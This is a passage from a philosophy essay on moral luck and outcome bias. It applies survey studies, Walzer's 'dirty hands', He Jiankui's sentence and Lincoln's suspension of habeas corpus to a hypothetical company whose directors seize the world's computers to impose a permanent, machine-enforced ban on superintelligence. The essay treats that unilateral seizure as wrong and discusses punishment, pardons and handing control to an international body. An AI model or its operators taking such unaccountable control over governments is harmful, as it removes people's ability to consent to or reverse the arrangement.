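The effects on permissibility were too small to distinguish from chance. Results were similar in a study where 320 people read both endings of a story about a toymaker who fails to test his paint for lead. Between 83% and 90% judged the lucky and unlucky toymakers alike on the first three questions, but only 55% did so on punishment.

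If an effect mostly disappears when people compare the cases, they would probably disown it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a related point about wording effects in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, arguing that experiments in which each person sees only one version can't properly show how unreliable our moral judgments are.

The study of the two mothers always presented Anna first, and some participants may have matched their answers only to look consistent. But anyone who did so at least accepted that the two cases call for the same answer.

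The effect of outcomes on punishment is harder to explain away, because more than a third of people still wanted to punish Anna more when they judged both mothers together. In *They should have known better*, 341 people judged a driver. The outcome only slightly affected how much they blamed her, but most of them punished her heavily if and only if she had been negligent and someone was harmed.

According to Kneer and Machery, the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported in 2008 that results strongly affect blame as well as punishment, but hardly affect judgments of wrongness. He thinks we judge wrongness mainly by what people intended and believed, and punishment partly by what they caused. Some of his disagreement with Kneer and Machery about blame may come from wording, since he asked about "blame" and they asked who was "blameworthy". He pointed this out to them, and unpublished findings by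 other researchers seemed to support him. A panel judging the directors should therefore settle its wording in advance, and vote on blame and punishment separately.

In 2010 Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe suggested that we blame unlucky people largely because they turned out to have false beliefs. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes a father who reasonably believes his son will stay out of the bath. People blamed him more if he was wrong, even when the boy came to no harm. If this is right, the directors' reputation depends partly on whether their control method was sound, even if the method never hurts anybody.

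### Did the result change the odds?

When people read about only one mother, they seem to blame Anna more because they think she took a bigger risk. In a further study with 566 people, those who read about Anna put the chance of an accident at 58.8%, and those who read about Beth at 47.4%. Those who read about Anna also thought more strongly that she *should* have known about the danger, though they didn't think she had known more about it.

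Kneer and Machery consider two explanations. Readers may have shown hindsight bias, or they may have reasoned sensibly, since a drowning is some evidence that leaving a child by a bath is dangerous.

The sensible explanation could be right. Suppose someone has seen eight such baths, and four ended in accidents. If the ninth ends badly, the accident rate becomes five in nine, or 56%, and if it ends well, it becomes four in nine, or 44%. That is about the same gap as in the study. But someone with better information should change their estimate much less, and someone who already knows the exact odds should not change it at all.

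In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń draw on ten experiments with 2,043 people to argue that judging the same act differently because of its outcome is mostly a mistake. In one story, a farmer houses fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She believes it won't flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on their kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a storm "that nobody saw coming" kills a worker and his two children. Readers of the second ending thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer's belief less well grounded, than readers of the first did. The difference was much smaller when the same people considered both endings.

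Better estimates of the odds would not remove the whole effect of results on punishment. In the farmer's case, judgments about risk and negligence accounted for only about a third of that effect. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) likewise found in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* that results affect blame mainly by changing how negligent the person seems, but affect punishment directly.

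### Has the puzzle disappeared?

Kneer and Machery think their findings largely dissolve the philosophical problem. It arises only if people accept the Control Principle and also judge lucky and unlucky people differently, and most people judge them differently only when they consider one case at a time. If most people no longer blame the unlucky person more when they compare the two cases, Hartman can't defend resultant luck by simply assuming we think the reckless driver who kills is more to blame.

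A defender of moral luck can accept all of these numbers. We usually judge one case at a time, and a pattern that recurs in those judgments may be better evidence of our commitments than survey answers comparing two cases side by side. Nagel's puzzle was about ordinary judgments that keep departing from a principle we accept on reflection.

But a habit can also be a persistent mistake. Drivers who always underestimate their speed are not committed to driving fast. If people blame Anna more because they overestimate the risk she took, they are mistaken about the risk. If the drowning really is evidence that the risk was high, they are blaming her for the risk, and the result is only a clue to it. Bad luck itself doesn't make her more blameworthy in either case. The direct effect on punishment doesn't support the defender's view either, because we may have reasons to punish harm more heavily,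 such as deterrence, that are unrelated to how much blame the person deserves.

Surveys can't settle whether the Control Principle is true, and nearly all of these participants were Westerners answering online. More importantly for the directors, the experiments didn't test their defenders' claim that a wrong choice can earn credit by producing something splendid. Beth's luck consists only in her son being alive, and nobody thinks she deserves thanks for it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against giving the failed directors extra blame than against giving the successful ones credit.

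### From surgeons to founders

The people who fill in these questionnaires don't know the surgeon's patients or the driver's victims. But someone who judges the founder of a state, or the directors who imposed the ban, usually lives in the world that the decision made, and may have a career or a marriage because of it. It would be surprising if this made them less biased, though none of these experiments measured it. Professional training doesn't reliably prevent outcome bias either. Kneer and Machery cite a survey in which outcomes affected how professional judges assessed a person's state of mind.

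Founders rarely leave a written estimate that 8% of such attempts fail. Without one, hindsight can bias the judge more, but the result is also better evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can tell us something about what the decider knew, if we don't already know it. Suppose the company's minutes have vanished, and the judge thinks it equally likely that they supported a 90% chance of success or a 50% chance. Before learning the result, the judge would estimate the chance at 70%. After learning that the ban worked, the judge should think it 64% likely that the minutes supported the 90% figure, and should raise the estimate to about 76%. If nothing else changes, the ban now looks better than the talks. A board whose gamble succeeds can therefore gain by losing its records, which is a good reason to hold missing records against it.

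In the replication of the surgery experiments, people rated the decision to operate lower when the physician had made it than when the patient had, but only if the operation failed (0.45 against 0.90). After a success they rated both at about 1.8. The story doesn't say that the physician lacked permission, so this is only a hint that people overlook missing authority when things go well. But it fits a familiar pattern in politics, where people question a leader's right to act mostly after things have gone wrong. A judge should therefore decide whether the gambler had authority, and write that down, before reading anything about the ten good years.

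### Precautions, and where they fail

Telling people to ignore the result is good advice, but it doesn't work very well. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises staff who review cases to consider what people knew at the time. Baron and Hershey's students agreed with that principle but still broke it, so people judging a decision need procedures that don't rely on willpower.

The best procedure is to hide the result from the person judging the decision. An assistant collects the documents that existed before the vote, removes the names, and gives them to readers who rate the decision. This could work for a hospital or a small bank. It can't work directly for a permanent worldwide ban, because readers would recognise the ban and could infer from their own survival that it hadn't killed everyone. The assistant could disguise the story, perhaps as one about a shipping company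 that seizes a strait to prevent a war, but the risk in the disguised story would be smaller, and the assistant would still know the result. Baron and Hershey suggest that a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it, as a death during surgery draws attention to the risk of death. An assistant who knows that the ban worked may therefore pick out confident memos and overlook an engineer's warning. It would help if an admirer and a critic of the ban each chose documents separately and the readers saw both selections in full.

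Kneer and Skoczeń tested three other remedies. Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to imagine a different outcome. Having an expert state what the probability had been beforehand worked best.

A judge who considers the case ten years later can use estimates that other people wrote down before the vote. Regulators could require companies to deposit such estimates with an outsider before any decision of this kind. Asking an expert works for a flood, because hydrologists have records of rivers. No such records exist for permanent bans, and every living expert knows how this one turned out, so asking one now might only replace the judge's hindsight bias with the expert's.

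The judge can also write two verdicts, one for success and one for catastrophe, as the outsider did the day before the ban. This method is weaker now because the judge lives in one of those outcomes and can only imagine the other. A judge who strongly favors the ban can also make the verdicts match by being lenient in both. One check is to imagine reading the lenient verdict aloud to the last survivors of the failed ban.

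Judging a lucky decider and an unlucky one in the same session avoids some of this, because both cases are real. The successful and failed coups that Meyersson studied could supply pairs, and so could two companies that disabled a rival's system, one without incident and one causing a blackout. But real pairs are never identical, and a judge who knows the results will easily find a difference that seems to explain them. For example, failed plotters tend to look like amateurs. The judge should rate each pair from the documents first and discuss the differences afterwards. The ban may have no unlucky counterpart, because nobody would have survived to judge it.

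The judge can still measure the bias. Two hundred readers could receive the disguised file, half with an ending in which the plan works and half with one in which it fails, and estimate the plan's chances as of the day of the vote. If the first group estimates 76% and the second 62%, the ending shifts estimates for this file by 14 points, seven times the gap between the ban and the talks. These readers have nothing at stake, so someone who has lived under the ban for ten years should probably assume that their own error is larger.

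## Deciding what to do about the decider and the arrangement

After judging the choice, someone still has to decide whether to punish the directors and whether to keep the ban. People could forgive a company that seized the world's computers to stop a disaster and still take the computers back. People also commonly keep an arrangement without forgiving whoever imposed it. William the Conqueror took England by force in 1066, and nobody now proposes to reverse the conquest.

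### Dirty hands

The directors' defenders may admit that the ban wronged people but argue that good leaders sometimes have to do wrong. The political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, called this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. He imagined a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in blocks of flats, set to go off within a day, and officials ask him to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it. Walzer thinks an order like this can be exactly right in utilitarian terms and still leave the politician guilty of a crime.

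Many philosophers find this contradictory, since it is hard to see how the best available act could be a crime. A utilitarian can say that the rule against torture is only a guideline, and that guilt is useful because it stops people breaking good rules too easily. Walzer replied that a politician who believed this would stop feeling guilty, because he would have no reason to think he had done anything wrong. He also pointed out that people who break moral rules usually offer excuses, which admit a fault, as well as justifications, which deny one.

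Walzer then asked what should happen to such a leader. Machiavelli wrote that "when the act accuses, the result excuses". On Walzer's reading, this means only that people come to think the results were worth it, or forget the crimes. The German sociologist Max Weber expected the leader to suffer inwardly for the rest of his life, but Walzer distrusted a punishment that the leader sets for himself. He preferred Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill for their cause and accept execution for the killing. Walzer thought Camus exaggerated a sensible idea, that a leader who does wrong for a good reason "must pay a determinate penalty", so that we honour him for the good he did and also punish him for the bad.

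A good result does not cancel the penalty. In a footnote, Walzer considers the view that such a leader is guilty only if the good he hoped for never comes. He answers that results have many causes, which may combine by chance. He writes that "history has no powers of absolution", though the victims might absolve the leader when they see how well things went.

Dirty hands better describes directors who block a deadly system on Friday because no government will listen. Walzer later applied the same idea to "supreme emergency" in war, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. The directors who imposed the ban did something wrong, and it wasn't the best option either, since negotiating was the better bet. They can claim some honour for the good world that followed, but much less than Walzer's politician.

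Walzer admitted that there is usually nobody to carry out the punishment, because people who do wrong for reasons of state tend to run the state. The directors are even harder to punish, because they have machines that can enforce a rule on every government.

### What a pardon pays for

Someone who finds Walzer's idea of a right but guilty act incoherent can still have a reason to punish successful gamblers. If success earns a pardon, the next board will know that when it decides whether to gamble.

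Suppose each director cares only about what happens to themselves. The fame and power from a successful ban are worth 40 to a director, a share of the credit for successful talks is worth 5, and dying in a catastrophe is worth −100. The law could pardon directors whose ban works, or it could give anyone who imposes a ban without authority a penalty worth −60.

| Choice | If it works | If catastrophe follows | Director's expected payoff |
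|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 5 | −100 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 100 = −16 |
| Impose the ban, with a pardon for success | 40 | −100 | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2 |
| Impose the ban, with a penalty for success | −20 | −100 | 0.7 × −20 − 0.3 × 100 = −44 |

With the pardon, a selfish director prefers the ban by 14 points, even though the ban is worse for the world and makes the director more likely to die. With the penalty, the director prefers the talks by 28 points. Any penalty above 20 would change the choice.

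The table has no penalty for failure because the worst failures leave no court to impose one. Threatening failed directors with any prison sentence, however long, would not change these numbers. Courts could punish only the boards that got lucky, even though singling them out seems harsh.

A fixed penalty can deter directors from a close bet without deterring them from a clearly necessary one in a real emergency. In the Friday example, doing nothing meant an 80% chance that everyone would die, which is worth −80 to a director. Blocking the system meant a 5% chance. With the same fame and the same penalty, blocking is worth 0.95 × −20 − 0.05 × 100 = −24, so even a selfish director would do it. If the penalty were as bad as death, which is about what Camus's assassins were willing to accept, blocking would be worth −62, and the director would still do it.

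The penalty works less well on overconfident people. Directors who think their ban has a 95% chance of working will impose it unless the penalty is above about 52. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, since the group that acts tends to be the one that most overrates its plan. A director who expects to save billions of lives may not care about prison, so penalties are no substitute for making such a ban physically difficult to impose.

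They also have to be believable. Once a gamble has paid off, punishing anyone for it is unpleasant and can't change what happened, and many people will be grateful. Directors can predict this. If they think there is only a one in four chance that anyone will impose the penalty of 60, it counts for only 15, and the ban becomes the better option for them again. A law that set the penalty before anyone gambled would be harder to forget than a general feeling that somebody should answer for it.

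### A sentence before the results

China punished an unauthorized, irreversible act without waiting to see how it would turn out. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, Lulu and Nana. A third edited child was born later. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a protein the virus uses to enter cells. He did this in secret, and KALW's *Chinese scientist who went to prison for a gene-therapy experiment* (2023) gives the charge against him as "illegal medical practices". A court sentenced him to three years in prison when the twins were about a year old.

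At the time, the technique was too new for anyone to know whether it was safe, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). It could have caused dangerous accidental mutations that the girls could pass on to their children. The court could convict him without knowing whether those mutations had occurred, because he had created the danger either way.

The news since then is fairly good. In 2025, He Jiankui told the journalist John Connolly that the twins were six and at primary school, that a single mother was raising the third girl, and that the children were "happy and healthy". But he has the most to gain from this account, and his team has only limited contact with the families. Only one of the three embryos had CCR5 fully disabled, so it is unclear whether the other two children got even the benefit he intended. Some effects might not appear for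 decades, or until the girls have children.

Everyone should be glad if the girls stay healthy all their lives, and the girls should have the same care and privacy as any other children. But their health wouldn't show that the sentence was a mistake, just as the directors' ten good years don't show that they had a right to gamble.

He Jiankui's punishment seems to be wearing off. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, which retells a New York Times interview, reports that he is living in a government-backed research centre near Beijing and has resumed gene-editing research, on mice. The authorities have taken his passport, but an unnamed sponsor provides a spacious flat and a bodyguard. An American academic who has known him for years thinks China now sees him as a potential asset. He once told the South China Morning Post, "I did it too quickly". He now makes no apology, says that people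 were not ready for his work, and expects recognition as a pioneer, at least in China. If he gets it, the next scientist in his position will have less reason to be deterred by prison.

He Jiankui's sentence may still have deterred others. McCarthy (2026), in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, calls him the only researcher known to have engineered human embryos for implantation. At least two American startups are now working on embryo editing. Cathy Tie, who heads one of them, Origin Genomics, told NPR that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban on regulators considering such experiments. She is asking permission, which He Jiankui did not do. This is weak evidence of deterrence, though, because the work is illegal in the United States and anyone who had copied him would have good reason to hide it.

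The case McCarthy reports is an uncomfortable comparison. A young girl died in a gene-editing trial at a Shanghai hospital. The treatment could not affect her descendants, and the hospital had an ethics board, which concluded that her death was "definitely related" to the treatment. But the penalties were minor, and neither the doctors nor their institutions made the death public. The university announced a full investigation only after Science magazine and Retraction Watch, a publication that tracks scientific misconduct, reported the death. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* reports that the scientist was later fired.

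So He Jiankui went to prison even though the three children are apparently healthy, while a child's death at first led to very little. The obvious difference is that he publicly announced what he had done. A rule that ignores results can be fair and still fail if people can break it in secret.

### Approval after the fact

Instead of punishing the directors, the people whose permission they needed might afterwards approve of what they did. This is called ratification.

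The best-known example is from the American Civil War. In April 1861, Abraham Lincoln authorized the army to suspend habeas corpus, the right to make a court decide whether a detention is lawful, along the military route between Philadelphia and Washington. The Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion, but the clause is in the article about Congress, which was not in session. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that the president could not suspend the right alone. Lincoln continued the suspension, and in July he openly defended it to Congress, asking whether all the laws but one should go unenforced to avoid breaking that one.

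Congress approved Lincoln's military measures that summer without mentioning habeas corpus, then argued about it for more than a year and a half. In March 1863, it passed an Act authorizing the president to suspend habeas corpus for the rest of the rebellion. The Act protected officers from lawsuits over arrests they had made on his orders. It also required the government to give courts lists of prisoners, and let judges release those whom a grand jury had not charged. The Act left unclear whether Lincoln had been entitled to suspend habeas corpus before then.

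The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed a general version of this in 2003. He argued that officials facing a calamity may break the law if they believe it is necessary to protect the public, provided they openly admit what they are doing. The people then decide, directly or through their representatives, whether to approve the officials' actions or hold them accountable. Gross thought that officials who could not be sure of approval would be slower to break the law.

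That uncertainty deters a selfish director only if punishment is likely enough. If voters forgive nine out of ten gambles that succeed, a penalty of 60 becomes an expected penalty of only 6, and a selfish director will impose the ban. Voters who already know that things went well will probably be that forgiving, because results strongly affect how people judge decisions. Congress had an advantage because it voted four months before the battle of Gettysburg, when nobody knew who would win the war.

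Approval also means little unless the people giving it know what the decider did, can realistically refuse, and can change something by refusing. Lincoln's case meets these conditions fairly well. Congress had his public explanation and could have refused. If it had, officers would have faced lawsuits and judges would have had stronger grounds for freeing prisoners. Even after the Union won the war, the Supreme Court ruled in 1866 that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open, though the ruling could not give back the months that people had spent in military prison.

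Suppose the directors publish all their records and the world holds a referendum on the ban. Sixty per cent vote against it, but the machines go on enforcing it because nobody can repeal it. The ban's permanence still allows disclosure, but people have no real chance to refuse it if their refusal changes nothing. A large vote in favour would be only weak evidence for the ban, because the ban has shaped what voters know and want.

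People could still vote on whether to imprison the directors or let them go. But the vote works only if the directors have first given up control of the enforcement systems, because a public that depends on the company's goodwill for its safety is not free to convict its directors.

### The case for letting success count

Gratitude is one good reason to go easier on directors whose gamble succeeded. They faced a danger that frightened them and kept their promise to prevent it. If they also took no money for it, refusing them any thanks would seem mean. Walzer's answer was to both thank people and punish them, which is awkward but consistent. The thanks should be modest, since the talks would probably have gone well too.

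Stability is a stronger reason to pardon the directors. A trial could divide the world into their admirers and their enemies. The directors also probably understand the enforcement systems better than anyone else, and if they expect to go to prison as soon as they hand over the controls, they will want to keep them. Dictators often refuse to retire for the same reason, and it may take a pardon to get them to leave.

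This is a case for pardoning people in return for giving up power, rather than because they succeeded. South Africa did something similar after apartheid, when its Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty for politically motivated crimes to people who fully disclosed what they had done. It refused most applicants, and they could not earn amnesty by showing that their cause had turned out well.

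A bargain like this need not make gambling attractive. Suppose the directors avoid prison but lose their power, profits and reputation, so that success is worth 0 to them instead of 40. Imposing the ban is then worth −30 to a director, compared with −16 for the talks. But directors who were 95% sure of their plan would value the ban at −5 and would still go ahead. The amnesty would therefore fail to deter very confident directors, but it may still be worth granting if the alternative is to leave the machines with the company for ever.

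The strongest reason is historical. David Hume wrote in 1748 that almost all existing governments had begun in usurpation or conquest. If an unlawful beginning permanently invalidated an arrangement, hardly any state would have authority, and the states whose courts might try the directors would lack it too.

Even the US Constitution began irregularly. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 were supposed to revise the Articles of Confederation, which could change only if all thirteen state legislatures agreed. They wrote a new constitution instead and declared that it would take effect once nine states had accepted it. Americans put up statues to the delegates, so the defenders can fairly ask why the directors, who may have prevented the end of the world, should go to prison.

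The delegates did ask, though. They published their text, and conventions in each state argued over it. North Carolina and Rhode Island at first refused to ratify, and stayed outside the new union until 1789 and 1790 respectively. Enslaved people and nearly all women had no vote on it, and the Constitution protected slavery. Because the Constitution could be changed, later generations were able to abolish slavery by amending it, after a terrible war.

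Old usurpations become tolerable largely because people can reform what the usurpers built, and a permanent ban does not allow this. The history also concerns whether to keep an arrangement. People obey Parliament because it makes laws they can live with and change, and they can do so without deciding whether William should have invaded. Existing states also come only from seizures of power that lasted, so they are a poor guide to how such attempts usually turn out.

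### Keeping the ban without its founders

People deciding about the ban should ask what will happen from now on. Whether the directors deserved to succeed is irrelevant to that question.

They can also decide on each part of the arrangement separately. Someone may think that forbidding superintelligence is wise, that a company should not control the machines that enforce the ban, and that nobody should have made the rule permanent. Control is probably the easiest part to change. An international body could take over the systems and records while the rule stays the same, and the company would stop profiting from what it did.

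Permanence is much harder to remove, and trying might be dangerous. Suppose engineers think they have found a way to make the ban repealable, but the attempt has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe everyone has so far escaped. If the systems have a 0.1% chance of running out of control each year, the risk of leaving them alone reaches 5% in about 51 years. At 1% a year, it takes about five years. People who care about their grandchildren have a reason to make the attempt in either case, but at 0.1% they could reasonably spend ten years looking for a safer method first.

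They should not treat that wait as consent. The body that runs the systems could publish the yearly risk, pay engineers to look for a way out, and ask people every ten years, including those born after the ban, whether they still want the rule. It could also promise to act on the answer as soon as anyone knows how. A vote to keep the rule would give it the mandate it never had, but the directors' sentence should stay the same. The body should also reject any proposal for a statue of the directors, because fame was part of the 40 points that made the ban worth imposing.
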